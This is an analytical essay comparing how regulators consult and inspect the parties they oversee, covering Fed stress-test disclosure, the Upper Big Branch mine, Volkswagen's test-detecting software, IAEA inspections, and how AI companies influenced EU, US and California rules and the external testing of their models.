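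These precautions do much less to protect the models. A bank that studied the equations in October 2025 had nearly a year to adjust its lending before 30 September 2026.

In February 2026 the Fed set the scenario for that year's stress test of 32 banks, but voted to leave the banks' capital buffers unchanged until it could consider public comments on the models. FindKnowDo's *FRB Finalizes 2026 Bank Stress Tests* reports that the freeze was to last through 2027. Michael Barr, a Fed governor and former vice chair for supervision, voted against it. In *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension* (2026), he argued that buffers should reflect banks' current risks and that the freeze was an example of the stagnation he had expected consultation to cause.

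Campbell (2026), in *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake*, reported that the June test showed the smallest fall in the banks' combined capital since the Fed reformed the tests in 2020. The banks may have become safer, but a milder scenario or more lenient models would also produce a smaller fall. Barr had described the proposed 2026 scenario as relatively mild, and objected to model changes that made the test less severe.

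On 30 September 2026, the Fed's board approved the final rules by six votes to one, with Barr opposed. The Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı's report, *Fed, bankaların stres testine yönelik değişiklikleri tamamladı*, lists the main changes. The Fed must seek comments every year on the scenarios and on material changes to the models. It will test banks with large trading businesses against two market shocks instead of one, and use whichever causes the larger loss. From 2028 it will base each bank's buffer on the average of its last two results, if the bank was tested in both years.

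The Fed expects the changes to cut year-to-year swings in capital requirements by about half without materially changing the total. Averaging two years of results could account for that reduction by itself. Each new test replaces the one from two years earlier, and the buffer moves by half the difference between them. If results vary independently from year to year, the typical change in the buffer is half as large as before. Steadier requirements therefore won't be evidence that public comments have made the models more accurate.

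### Barr's objections and Bowman's case

Michelle Bowman, who succeeded Barr as vice chair for supervision, led the changes. Bowman (2025), in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, argued that banks need to understand a requirement to plan for it, and that outside criticism would make the models more reliable. She also regretted that the Fed had acted only when a lawsuit became inevitable.

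Her due process argument is persuasive when a bank wants to challenge its own result. A bank has 15 days to ask the Fed to reconsider its buffer, and Goldman Sachs won a small reduction this way in 2024. But it is hard to find a mistake in a calculation without seeing the equations. The Fed also proposed showing each bank more detail about its own result, which could meet part of this need without revealing every equation to every bank before the next test.

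The banks' claim to comment on the models themselves depends on treating the models as rules. Someone who sees a model as a measuring instrument may see little reason to let those being measured inspect it in advance. The Fed's models are both instruments and rules, because they measure a bank's risks and determine how much capital it must hold.

In *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, Barr (2025) raised ten objections to the October proposal. He expected banks to move into assets whose risks the published models underestimate, and to buy temporary protection that would be unrealistic to maintain in a crisis. If many banks chose the same assets, one mistake in the models could weaken all of those banks at once. He also feared that banks would put less effort into measuring their own risks.

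In their lawsuit, the associations had already answered the argument about gaming. They said that supervisors could stop a bank from manipulating its results, and that if a bank can improve its score without becoming safer, the model is faulty and public comment could help to fix it. But public comment can help only with faults that somebody reports. A bank that profits from an error in how the model treats office loans has no reason to mention it. A rival that makes few office loans might report it, and so might an academic, but neither knows what is in the bank's loss records.

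Barr also argued that banks will object where a model overstates their losses and keep quiet where it understates them, so even if every comment is correct, answering them will tend to reduce requirements. The Fed could offset this by looking for the opposite errors itself, but its staff will also have to answer the banks' comments every year, and Barr doubted they had the time or people even for that.

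An earlier dispute over capital rules can be used to support either side. In 2023 US regulators proposed higher requirements and received heavy criticism, including from small businesses, civil-rights advocates and academics. Barr, then vice chair, was among the officials who promised substantial changes. The associations cite this as proof that comments improve rules and that banks aren't the only critics. But the criticism pushed requirements down, as Barr worries comments will.

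The two market shocks in the final rules are a small piece of evidence against him, because using the larger of the two losses can only make the test harder for a trading bank than using either shock alone. Campbell (2026), in *Fed's Bowman previews new twists in stress test reforms*, reported that two provisions of the final framework came from public comments. The comments therefore did influence the rules, but this doesn't show whether they made the test stricter or easier overall.

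Barr calculated that if the Fed had used its new models of credit, market and operational risk in 2024 or 2025, projected capital ratios would have been about one percentage point higher than under the old models. His best-known figure, about $115 billion, is the extra capital the tested banks would together have had left after the imagined recession. It does not measure how far requirements would fall. Smaller projected losses usually lead to smaller buffers, but no buffer can go below 2.5%, so a bank already at that level would get no reduction.

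The figure also leaves out changes to the model of banks' revenue, which the Fed expected to offset most of the difference. The Federal Reserve (2025) estimated that its proposals as a whole would not materially change capital requirements. Barr doubted that the offset would last, because the revenue model would rely on the industry's own estimates of some income and costs, and banks would have a reason to make those estimates more optimistic. The Fed has not settled this part of the dispute, and when it approved the final rules, it also asked for comments on a revised model of non-interest income.

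Barr's objection about irreversibility doesn't depend on any estimate. The Fed could have published the models a year later, but it can't make them secret again once banks have read them. Barr thought the Fed should first have asked for comments on whether to disclose the models at all. It could also have shown them to outside experts bound to secrecy, as it had done since 2012 through a council of academics. That would have brought some of the criticism Bowman wanted with less risk of gaming, though it would not have satisfied banks that claimed a right to see the rules themselves.

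Barr also warned that a model the Fed can change only after a lengthy public process will become outdated. This happened to the stress test for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two giant US mortgage companies. Their regulator wrote the test into a published regulation in 2001, and Frame, Gerardi and Willen found in a 2015 study that the regulator never updated the model's estimates as lending changed. Both companies were still passing in 2008, shortly before the government had to take them over. The Fed cites the study in its proposal as an example of a stale model. The Fed's new process is more flexible, since the equations are not part of the regulation and minor changes need no comment period, but larger changes will still take longer to make.

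### What later data could decide between them

Barr expects banks to hold less capital above the required amount once the test becomes predictable. Bowman's supporters expect this too, because banks would no longer need protection against unexplained jumps. A fall in this extra capital would therefore not prove Barr right, since the two sides disagree about whether it would be a sign of efficiency or fragility.

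Lending patterns would be more informative. The Fed collects data on individual loans every month, and the largest banks run their own stress tests. Researchers could look for loans on which the published models project much smaller losses than the banks' own models do, and see whether tested banks made more of them after October 2025. Slightly smaller banks that don't take the test could serve as a comparison group. If only the tested banks moved into those loans, gaming would be the likely explanation, because a general boom in office lending would show up in both groups.

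Researchers could also look for temporary changes around 30 September. If banks reduced risky holdings every September and rebuilt them in October, they would be acting like the US counties whose air was cleaner on days monitors ran.

The Fed could run a better test by keeping a second set of models secret and not using them to set buffers. If a bank's projected losses fall steadily under the published models but not the secret ones, the bank is probably exploiting errors in the published models. If they fall under both, the bank has more likely become safer. The Fed would have to keep the secret models up to date and accurate enough to trust.

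Barr's prediction about one-sided comments is the easiest to check. The Federal Reserve already publishes a summary of the comments on its scenarios and explains the changes it makes. If it also reported how much each accepted comment raised or lowered projected losses, anyone could add up the effects over several years. A total close to zero would count against Barr, while a large reduction would support him unless the old models had overstated losses, as many banks believe.

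Only actual losses can show whether the models have become more accurate. If Bowman is right, the gap between projected and actual losses will shrink, but if Barr is right, the models will underestimate losses, especially on the kinds of loans that grew fastest after disclosure. Smaller downturns, such as a slump in office property, could give some evidence, but a severe recession may not come for many years.

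Christopher Appel, a former Fed official now at the advocacy group Better Markets, argues that the Fed should stop using its stress test to set capital requirements and instead use it flexibly to find weaknesses and make banks correct them, according to 鲍 in *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, a Chinese news report. Banks would then gain much less from gaming the test. But a bank that disagreed with its supervisors might also find it easier to ignore the result, and the Fed would still need another way to decide how much capital each bank should hold.

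### Warnings passed underground at Upper Big Branch

Inspectors kept their visits to the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia secret, but its owner, Massey Energy, still managed to warn its staff. An explosion at the mine on 5 April 2010 killed 29 miners. Massey was then one of the largest American coal companies.

Inspectors from the federal Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA) had to pass a guarded gate on their way in. Guards announced their arrival over the mine's radio, and surface staff passed the warning on by telephone, sometimes in code, although federal law banned such warnings. Inspectors then had to travel a long way underground to reach the places where miners were cutting coal, which gave crews time to hang ventilation curtains, spread crushed limestone over coal dust to make it less explosive, or stop work altogether.

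In findings published in December 2011, MSHA concluded that worn cutting teeth on a machine had struck sandstone and ignited a small amount of methane, and that faulty water sprays had failed to put out the flame. The fire set off a methane explosion, which ignited coal dust that the company had allowed to build up through much of the mine. MSHA also found that managers had intimidated miners who might complain, and had recorded hazards in a book for their own use while leaving many of them out of the official book that inspectors read.

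The warnings can explain only part of what went wrong. Crews could quickly clean up the area an inspector was about to visit, but not miles of tunnels. Inspectors issued more than 500 citations and orders at the mine in 2009 alone, so they already knew it was dangerous. A computer error had kept it off a list of mines that MSHA was considering for tougher enforcement. MSHA's review of its own conduct found that inspectors had missed or failed to act on serious problems, including with coal dust.

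Several people went to prison. A jury convicted Hughie Stover, the mine's head of security, of lying to investigators and trying to have documents destroyed, and he received three years. He had told investigators that company policy forbade guards to give warnings, although he had told the guards to give them. Gary May, a superintendent, pleaded guilty to conspiring to obstruct MSHA and received 21 months. He admitted giving warnings, hiding violations and having a methane detector rewired so that a machine could keep running. David Hughart, who ran other Massey mines, received 42 months after admitting similar conduct.

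In 2015 a jury convicted Don Blankenship, Massey's former chief executive, of conspiring to break mine safety standards, a misdemeanour, and acquitted him of the more serious charges. The judge sentenced him to one year in prison, the maximum.

After the explosion, MSHA changed how it conducted some surprise inspections. Teams arrived during evening or night shifts, took control of the mine's telephones on arrival, and went straight underground. Inspectors who arrive without notice still need to reach the evidence before a warning does. A Las Vegas restaurant inspector faces the same problem on a smaller scale at the second restaurant on a round.

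### The laboratory test that Volkswagen's cars recognised

Volkswagen's cars could detect an emissions test, so the company didn't need to know when regulators would run one. American regulators checked exhaust gases by running cars on rollers in a laboratory, following a published pattern of speeds and stops. The fixed pattern allowed them to compare models fairly and to repeat a disputed measurement. But testing this way was also quite unlike ordinary driving. For instance, the wheels turned while the steering wheel stayed still, and the speed followed a pattern no real journey would match.

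Volkswagen engineers wrote software that detected emissions tests from clues such as steering, speed and how long the engine had been running. It turned the pollution controls fully on during tests and reduced them on the road, where the cars released up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, which damage people's lungs. About 11 million cars worldwide had software of this kind, including nearly half a million in the United States with the engine involved in the first American case.

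Researchers at West Virginia University were not looking for fraud when they found that two Volkswagen diesels polluted far more on the road than in the laboratory. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, had paid them to measure diesel cars in normal driving, expecting the American versions to be clean. In 2013 they tested three cars on ordinary roads with portable instruments. A Volkswagen Jetta exceeded the legal emissions limit by 15 to 35 times and a Passat by 5 to 20 times. A BMW mostly stayed within the limit, so it was achievable on the road. Both Volkswagens passed when California's regulator tested them in its laboratory.

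Regulators then asked Volkswagen to explain. For more than a year, the company blamed technical faults and unusual driving conditions. In December 2014 it recalled about 500,000 cars for a software update. California's regulator retested the cars and found that the update had reduced emissions only slightly. Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015, after regulators made clear they would not approve the next year's diesel models without a proper explanation. The company pleaded guilty to criminal charges in 2017 and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in US criminal and civil penalties.

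The regulators were right to ask Volkswagen, since an honest company might have had a real fault to report. Volkswagen could exploit the conversation for so long because only it knew what the software did. New measurements and the threat to withhold approval ended the delay, and more meetings probably would not have.

American regulators had seen the same trick by 1998, when seven makers of truck engines settled charges that their engines ran more cleanly in the official test than on the highway. Officials responded by measuring trucks on the road, but still tested cars mainly in the laboratory. A week after the Volkswagen case became public, the US Environmental Protection Agency told carmakers that it would add other driving tests to look for software that cheated the official one, and it refused to describe them. It kept the published laboratory test for setting the standard and used the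 secret tests to check whether laboratory results were reliable.

The European Union added a road test too, but its member states softened it. In October 2015 they agreed to let new diesel models emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit on the road, a larger margin than the European Commission had proposed. Carmakers had lobbied for generous margins, and they had a fair technical point, because portable instruments are less accurate than laboratory ones and real traffic varies. But instrument error could not justify a margin that large, and the EU later reduced it to 1.43 times the limit and then to 1.1. The carmakers' advice helped officials see that some margin was necessary, but it was a poor guide to how large the margin should be.

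### Inspecting only the agreed sites in Iraq

Nuclear inspectors have to consult the party they oversee more than most regulators do, because that party is a sovereign state that can refuse to let them in. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries don't use civilian nuclear material for weapons. Under the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, a country without nuclear weapons agrees to declare its nuclear material and let inspectors verify the declaration. Before the 1990s, routine inspections covered only agreed points in declared facilities. The IAEA usually gave advance notice, and a country could reject individual inspectors.

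Iraq accepted these inspections, and the IAEA checked its research reactors, mostly at a site called Tuwaitha, about twice a year. The inspectors had permission to check only whether the declared uranium was still there, and they found it in place. Meanwhile, Iraq was secretly building equipment to enrich uranium, partly at other sites and partly in buildings at Tuwaitha that the inspectors didn't visit.

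The regular schedule also gave Iraq an opportunity to divert nuclear material. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq began a crash plan to make one bomb from the enriched uranium in its inspected reactor fuel. The inspectors checked the fuel that November and found nothing missing. Iraq could then expect several months before the next visit. The Gulf War interrupted the plan, and the IAEA learned about it only in 1995, after a senior Iraqi official defected.

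Iraq's defeat in 1991 let the United Nations impose a much tougher regime, under which inspectors could go anywhere. That June, they arrived at a military site near Fallujah and saw trucks driving away with large pieces of enrichment equipment. Iraqi guards fired in the air, but the inspectors got photographs. Access at short notice worked because it forced Iraq to move heavy equipment while the inspectors watched.

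The IAEA could not impose such terms on countries that had not lost a war. It could already request special inspections at other places, but it had to consult the state, which could refuse. North Korea refused in 1993, and the IAEA could only report it to the UN Security Council. Member states therefore negotiated a new agreement, the Additional Protocol, which the IAEA's board approved in 1997.

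A country that accepts the protocol has to declare much more, including uranium mines, relevant research and factories that make parts for enrichment machines. Inspectors can visit more places, normally with 24 hours' notice. If they are already at a nuclear site, they can ask to see another building there with two hours' notice, or less in exceptional cases. They can also wipe surfaces to collect microscopic particles of nuclear material.

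Even long notice does limited damage to an inspection when the evidence is hard to remove. A country given two hours' notice may be able to lock away documents, but it can rarely remove every trace of uranium from a building. In 2003, before Iran had accepted the protocol, it delayed sampling for months at Kalaye Electric, a workshop in Tehran, and renovated the building. The samples still contained particles of enriched uranium, and Iran later admitted that it had tested enrichment machines there.

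The protocol also gives the overseen party a hearing. If inspectors find something that doesn't match a country's declaration, they must usually let the country explain before they demand access to the place in question. They can skip this step if the delay would defeat the purpose of the visit. Countries can also restrict what inspectors see to protect commercial secrets, as long as the inspectors can still do their job. These protections helped make the protocol acceptable to governments that would never have agreed to inspections anywhere at any time.

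The Additional Protocol is voluntary. More than 140 countries have brought it into force, but Argentina, Brazil and Egypt still had not in 2024. Iran applied it from late 2003 until 2006 and again from 2016 until 2021. Short notice for a particular visit therefore depends on a government's continuing consent to the whole arrangement, and a government with something to hide has the strongest reason to withhold that consent. Other countries can see a refusal and treat it as a warning, though they may disagree about what to do next.

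### What uneventful years leave out

MSHA studied Upper Big Branch closely, but nobody studied as closely the mines where guards gave the same warnings of inspections and nothing exploded. Accident reports can show how common such warnings were at mines that exploded, but not how common they were at all mines, and both figures are needed to tell whether mines with warnings were more likely to explode. Suppose staff had received warnings at 80% of the mines that exploded. If staff at 80% of all mines received them, mines with warnings would be no more likely to explode than the others. If staff at only 20% of all mines did, mines with warnings would be 16 times as likely to explode.

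Successful consultation leaves even less of a record. If a carmaker points out that a proposed road test would fail clean cars in cold weather, and officials correct the test, there is no scandal to investigate. Nor is there one if a government drops a plan for a secret enrichment plant because inspectors would find the particles. The Fed's dispute has left an unusually full record of the arguments, but no bank has yet gone through a severe recession under the published models.

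Agencies could collect some of the missing evidence by picking a few uneventful sites at random each year and examining them as thoroughly as they would after a disaster. At a mine, investigators would compare telephone records with inspectors' arrival times, look for a second set of books and interview miners in private. They would then know how often mines that have had no disaster are warned of inspections.

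## How AI companies were consulted on the rules for AI

Officials in Brussels, Washington and California asked AI companies for advice while writing rules for the most capable models. The European Union ran a consultation with about 1,000 participants and also met the companies separately. The White House consulted a small number of companies in private. In California, companies lobbied over a bill whose text was public throughout. The governor vetoed it, and a group of experts studied the question before the legislature passed a different bill.

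### Who took part in the EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models, the companies behind systems such as ChatGPT, to document their models and have a policy for obeying copyright law. Providers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks". The Act states these duties broadly, so a Code of Practice explains how to meet them. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must still show that it complies with the Act.

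Thirteen independent experts, whom the European Commission appointed as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups, wrote the Code. The process began on 30 September 2024 with an online meeting of nearly 1,000 people. The chairs published three drafts, in November, December and March, and took written comments on each. The final Code appeared on 10 July 2025.

Model providers also got their own workshops with the chairs. The European Commission's *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers* (2024) explains that the Code is mainly addressed to these companies, so they should be able to discuss it directly with its drafters. Participants could repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. The Commission's AI Office promised to send a summary of each discussion to everyone in the wider process.

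Two groups that campaign against corporate lobbying, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, interviewed participants and collected companies' lobbying papers. According to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, the other participants never received those summaries. About 350 organisations outside the workshops, including rights groups, universities and smaller businesses, had to submit questions through an app before each meeting. Participants voted on the questions, and the AI Office normally considered the ten most popular. During the meetings, participants could react with emojis but couldn't speak or type comments. A representative of European writers asked for a list of participants and didn't get one, so she wrote down the names on her screen to find possible allies.

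Google made the opposite complaint in a private meeting with the Commission in January 2025, saying that model developers were "heavily outweighed by other stakeholders". A lobbying paper in the German parliament's register, *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, described the working groups as led by members of civil society. Google was right about the numbers, since only about 30 companies were on the list for the provider workshops. But companies that can talk to the people drafting the code will probably influence it more than a larger group that can only vote on what to ask them.

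According to Kroet, in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*, a Commission spokesman denied any "structural favouring" and said that all participants had the same opportunity through the same channels. That is hard to reconcile with the Commission's own announcement of separate workshops. Its original reason for the workshops, that the chairs drafting the measures needed to know whether companies could carry them out, is a better defence. But it doesn't explain why others couldn't read what the companies had said.

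The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025) explains that the chairs planned extra workshops for civil society and for businesses that use the models. These workshops came only after the third draft, and a participant from the free-expression group Article 19 told Corporate Europe Observatory that the organisers had said only minor changes were still possible.

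The Commission also hired three outside organisations with business ties to the companies to help run the process. One was a Microsoft partner, another belonged to a consultancy that works with Amazon and Google, and the third was a think tank whose paying members include Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft. Kroet (2025), in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*, reported that the campaigners were taking the matter to the European Ombudsman, which investigates complaints about EU institutions. A professor of public management told the campaigners that such ties don't automatically amount to a conflict of interest. The consultants didn't write the Code, but insiders said they reviewed or summarised written comments for the drafters. A biased summary could weaken an argument before the chairs saw it.

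### Three provisions, draft by draft

The campaigners' best evidence of company influence is a comparison of the drafts with the companies' requests. The table tracks three provisions that companies wanted to change. Its entries for the second and third drafts come from Corporate Europe Observatory's account.

| Provision | Second draft (December 2024) | Third draft (March 2025) | Final Code (July 2025) |
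|---|---|---|---|
| Large-scale illegal discrimination | A systemic risk that providers must assess | Moved to a list of other risks for possible consideration | Not one of the four named risks, but providers must consider risks to fundamental rights when looking for others |
| Datasets obtained from others | Check them for copyright problems | Make "reasonable efforts" to obtain adequate information | No separate measure |
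| Output that infringes copyright | A ban on infringing uses of the model | "Reasonable efforts" to reduce the risk | "Appropriate and proportionate" safeguards to prevent it, and a ban on infringing uses in the terms of service |

Google and Microsoft used identical wording to ask for discrimination to become an optional risk, which suggests that they coordinated or copied from a common source, such as a trade association. The chairs made the change, but they may have had a legal reason for it, so the matching requests don't show that the companies persuaded them. The AI Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and much simpler software can discriminate against job applicants. But the definition also mentions harm to fundamental rights, so the chairs could have justified keeping discrimination as a required risk.

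The copyright provisions didn't all move in the companies' favour. The drafters weakened and then removed the duty to check other people's datasets, but they made the measure on infringing output firmer in the final Code than in the third draft. Andrews reports in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that a technology trade association complained that the final provisions on copyright complaints and opt-outs had got worse for companies. Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act, said that model providers had won important concessions and that members of Parliament had secured protections for copyright and fundamental rights.

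A later complaint allows a stricter test of whether the Code serves the public interest, because it compares the Code with the statute it is meant to implement. That is close to the standard Carpenter proposed for accusations of capture. The AI Act requires providers to keep up-to-date information on the energy used to develop a model, but the Code allegedly exempts them in some circumstances. Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies* (2026) reports that the Ombudswoman's inquiry began in February 2026 after a member of the European Parliament complained. If the Code does excuse companies from something the Act requires, that would be better evidence of harm than a change between two drafts, though it wouldn't show who asked for the exemption.

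### Paying for signatures with concessions

Access was most unequal at the end. *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, June 2025) said that the Commission had held separate meetings with a few leading US companies and given only them the latest version of the text. Paul Nemitz had recently retired as a senior Commission official, and Amin Oueslati works for a non-profit organisation on AI governance. After the final Code came out, several members of Parliament asked in a letter, quoted by Andrews, why the Commission hadn't consulted Parliament about significant late changes when most providers had reportedly received the full final draft. They objected to the removal of some public transparency measures and to weaker provisions on assessing and reducing risk.

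Nemitz and Oueslati explain why the Commission might have done this. Some officials had come to judge the Code by how many large companies signed it, so a company could demand changes by threatening not to sign. This made the consultation more like a negotiation. Nemitz and Oueslati argue that the Commission had more bargaining power than it used, because the Act would bind the companies whether or not they signed, and the Commission could make the Code official without their signatures.

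About 26 companies had signed the EU's AI Code by 1 August 2025, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) now lists 21 companies that signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. It called the copyright provisions "clearly over-reach", according to The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Meta refused to sign any of the Code.

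Meta announced in February 2025, months before the text was final, that it wouldn't sign. Nemitz and Oueslati take this as a sign that companies' decisions to sign had little to do with the Code's content. If so, weakening it to win Meta over was probably futile. The concessions may have helped persuade other companies, but signing also gave them a simpler way to show that they complied, and nobody knows how many would have signed a stricter version.

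### The US executive order that took two attempts

The White House began its consultation in the spring of 2026, after Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from general release because it was so good at finding weaknesses in software. Officials planned an executive order, a written instruction from the president to federal agencies. Executive orders don't require notice and comment.

From late April, the Office of the National Cyber Director met OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and other large companies, separately and together. The companies gave feedback and said which wording they wouldn't accept. TechCentral.ie's *Division in the White House after Trump scraps executive order on AI* (2026) reports that the office's lawyer asked them to sign non-disclosure agreements, and that the executive order skipped the usual process of government departments reviewing each other's drafts. *Tech billionaires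 convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) reports that officials from several departments nevertheless spent weeks negotiating the wording. According to Startmag, company executives attended two review sessions on 20 May, the day before the planned signing.

People outside this circle could only write open letters. More than 60 conservative figures, including Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon, asked the president to require tests of powerful models before release. Kahn also describes a poll in which 79% of Republican voters supported testing before release and 87% wanted the government to be able to block models that threaten national security. The Future of Life Institute, an AI safety group and therefore also an interested party, published the poll.

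The draft was milder than what these voters wanted. Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* printed the leaked text in full. Developers could volunteer to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 90 days before releasing them to other "trusted partners", who would use the models to protect important computer systems. The National Security Agency would use classified tests to decide which models counted. The draft said that it didn't authorise mandatory licensing.

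President Trump called off the signing on 21 May, about three hours before the ceremony, when some executives were already flying to Washington. He said he disliked parts of the order and didn't want to endanger America's lead over China.

The press gave several explanations. Cai, Haslett and Wendler (2026), in *Trump yanked AI order after David Sacks raised industry concerns*, reported that Sacks, a venture capitalist who had been Trump's AI adviser, called the president that morning. He warned that the order would slow American companies and that a later government might make the voluntary reviews compulsory. Sacks had been briefed on the order, and officials had believed he supported it. Another reason they gave was that several chief executives couldn't attend the ceremony at short notice.

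Semafor reported that Musk, Sacks and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had persuaded the White House to stop the order. Musk denied this and said that Trump had spoken to him only after deciding not to sign. Meta also said that Zuckerberg spoke to Trump afterwards, according to *Who killed Trump's AI order?* (Pigman, 2026). Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* reported that all three men spoke to Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning, but quoted a source who said the main reason for Trump's decision was that he "just hates regulation".

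Most of these accounts rely on anonymous sources, some of whom may have wanted to share out the blame or the credit. Even if all three calls came before the decision, a president who already disliked regulation may not have needed much persuading.

The companies also disagreed with each other. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the voluntary reviews, while some industry officials pushed to shorten the 90 days to 14. Frazier and Rozenshtein point out in *AI Governance by Phone Call* (2026) that taking part in a review delays a model's release, so companies that expect to take part have a reason to want their rivals included. The answer an official gets about what "industry" thinks may therefore depend on which company they ask.

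### What changed by 2 June

Trump signed the order on 2 June. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the signed text, cuts the review window from 90 days to 30 and otherwise differs from the leaked draft only in small details of wording. Both texts are public, so anyone can check claims about what each side won. A source quoted in Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) credited Sacks with pushing for the shorter window, the voluntary framework and the ban on mandatory licensing. The May draft already contained the voluntary framework and, word for word, the ban. Sacks may have won those two points earlier, but they didn't result from the cancellation.

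WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* describes how senior officials, including the president's chief of staff and the treasury secretary, revived the order. Executives at several of the largest AI companies had told the administration that it couldn't put the matter off forever. Trump signed once he felt enough of the industry would accept 30 days. The companies had no formal veto, but their agreement seems to have been nearly a condition for signing.

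It isn't clear whether the shorter window made the public worse off. Frazier and Rozenshtein cite a policy analyst who noted that developers had recently released six models in three months. With a 90-day review, the government's testers might have had all six waiting at once. But 30 days leaves less time to find and repair weaknesses in the software that banks and hospitals use. Outsiders can't judge the change without knowing how long the tests and repairs take, which the government hasn't published.

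The order gave agencies 60 days to design the voluntary framework with developers. In August, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that the administration planned to give the details only to participating companies. Keeping the tests classified makes sense, since developers could otherwise game them and foreign governments might learn from them. But letting only the companies read the framework mainly prevents researchers, legislators and allied governments from checking what the companies agreed to, and it doesn't stop those companies from gaming the tests. Companies signed a separate, wider voluntary accord in September.

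### California's two bills

California's first attempt, Senate Bill 1047, was more demanding than the White House order. State senator Scott Wiener introduced it in February 2024. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and required developers to write a safety plan, be able to shut the model down, and take precautions against disasters such as mass deaths or at least $500 million in damage.

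In July 2024 Anthropic published a letter offering to support the bill if legislators amended it. The company objected to a new state agency for frontier models and to letting the state sue developers over poor precautions before any harm had happened. In August an Assembly committee made several changes:

- It dropped the new agency but kept a board of experts, now inside an existing department.
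- It limited lawsuits before any harm had occurred, though the attorney general could still ask a court to stop a dangerous activity.
- It replaced criminal penalties for false safety statements with civil ones.
- It required developers to take "reasonable care" instead of giving "reasonable assurance" that their models were safe.
- It protected people who spend less than $10 million adapting someone else's model.

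Wiener said openly that Anthropic had proposed some of these amendments. The last one mainly helped start-ups and academics, who had also criticised the bill. Anthropic's chief executive then wrote to the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he wasn't certain. OpenAI, Google and Meta still opposed the bill, and OpenAI argued that the federal government should make such rules. Musk supported it. Two years later, newspapers reported that he had helped to stop the much milder federal order.

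Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, although amendments had won over one large developer. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a model was used in a risky setting. This reasoning would support a broader law, which most of the companies didn't want. He may also have had private reasons, since several prominent Democrats in Congress had asked him to veto the bill and the companies had warned that it would damage the state's economy.

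On the same day, Newsom announced that he would work with outside experts on new rules. The computer scientists Fei-Fei Li and Jennifer Chayes and the former state supreme court judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar led the group. They published a draft report in March 2025, invited public comments, and published the final version in June. Li had publicly opposed the vetoed bill and had co-founded an AI company, but the group still recommended more than most companies had asked for, including publication of safety information, protection for whistleblowers, reporting of serious incidents and independent outside checks.

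Wiener used the report to expand a second bill, Senate Bill 53. Anthropic endorsed it, and Newsom signed it a year after the veto. The law requires the largest developers to publish and follow their safety plans, describe their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model, and report serious incidents to the state. It also protects employees who report dangers. The state can seek fines of up to $1 million per violation.

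The second law requires less than the first bill did. It doesn't require a way to shut models down or impose a general duty to take reasonable care. A July 2025 version would have required yearly independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before the final vote, even though the experts had argued for independent checks. The expert group may have made a law possible by moving the debate from liability to transparency, but Newsom might have signed any bill that was mild enough.

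### Whether open consultation led to different rules

Companies won weaker wording on points they cared about in all three places, so an open process doesn't prevent that. The EU's rules and California's second law are more detailed than the White House order, and companies can be fined for breaking the duties behind them. These differences probably come from legal and political circumstances rather than from openness. The EU had already passed a binding law before it began drafting the Code, and California was passing a statute, while the White House was designing a voluntary scheme under a president who opposed regulation.

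Openness more clearly affected who could object before the decision was final. When the EU's third draft appeared in March 2025, writers, rights groups and members of Parliament had four months to protest. The final Code was firmer on infringing output, and their protests may have helped. In Washington, most outsiders first saw the 90-day draft through a leak, after Trump had cancelled the signing. Aides wrote the final text on the morning he signed it, so anyone who preferred 60 days to 30 had little chance to argue for it.

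These changes may have had causes other than the companies' requests. While Google and Microsoft were lobbying the Code's drafters, the US government was criticising the EU's digital rules, and the Commission was promising to reduce burdens on business. Any of these could have weakened the third draft. In California, the amendments that Anthropic wanted may also have been needed to win the votes of legislators who had never read its letter.

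The campaigners also looked mainly at requests that succeeded. Suppose that companies asked the Code's drafters for 200 changes and got 20, while civil society groups asked for 100 and got 30. A report on the companies' 20 successes would suggest that they dominated the process, although they succeeded only a third as often as the civil society groups. If the companies had instead got 120 of their 200 changes, the same 20 examples would understate their influence.

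The chairs could have provided much of the missing evidence by publishing a list of the main changes to each draft, along with the requests received on each point, who made them, and why they were accepted or rejected. The companies could still have explained technical problems in private, and outsiders could have checked whether the chairs acted on a good argument or on a threat not to sign.

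## Testing, auditing and board oversight of AI companies

A food inspector can buy a meal without telling the owner who she is, and anyone can test a released AI model in much the same way. But outsiders can't test an unreleased model without the company knowing, because it runs only on computers that the company controls. Someone at the company has to open an account for the testers, choose which version they get and decide which safeguards to leave on.

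### What the developer can influence

A company that controls testers' access to its AI model can shape what they find and report. It can let them in five days before the release, when a bad finding would be awkward to act on. It can limit them to one risk, such as cyberattacks, or to the chat window that customers use. It can also require them by contract to get its approval before they publish.

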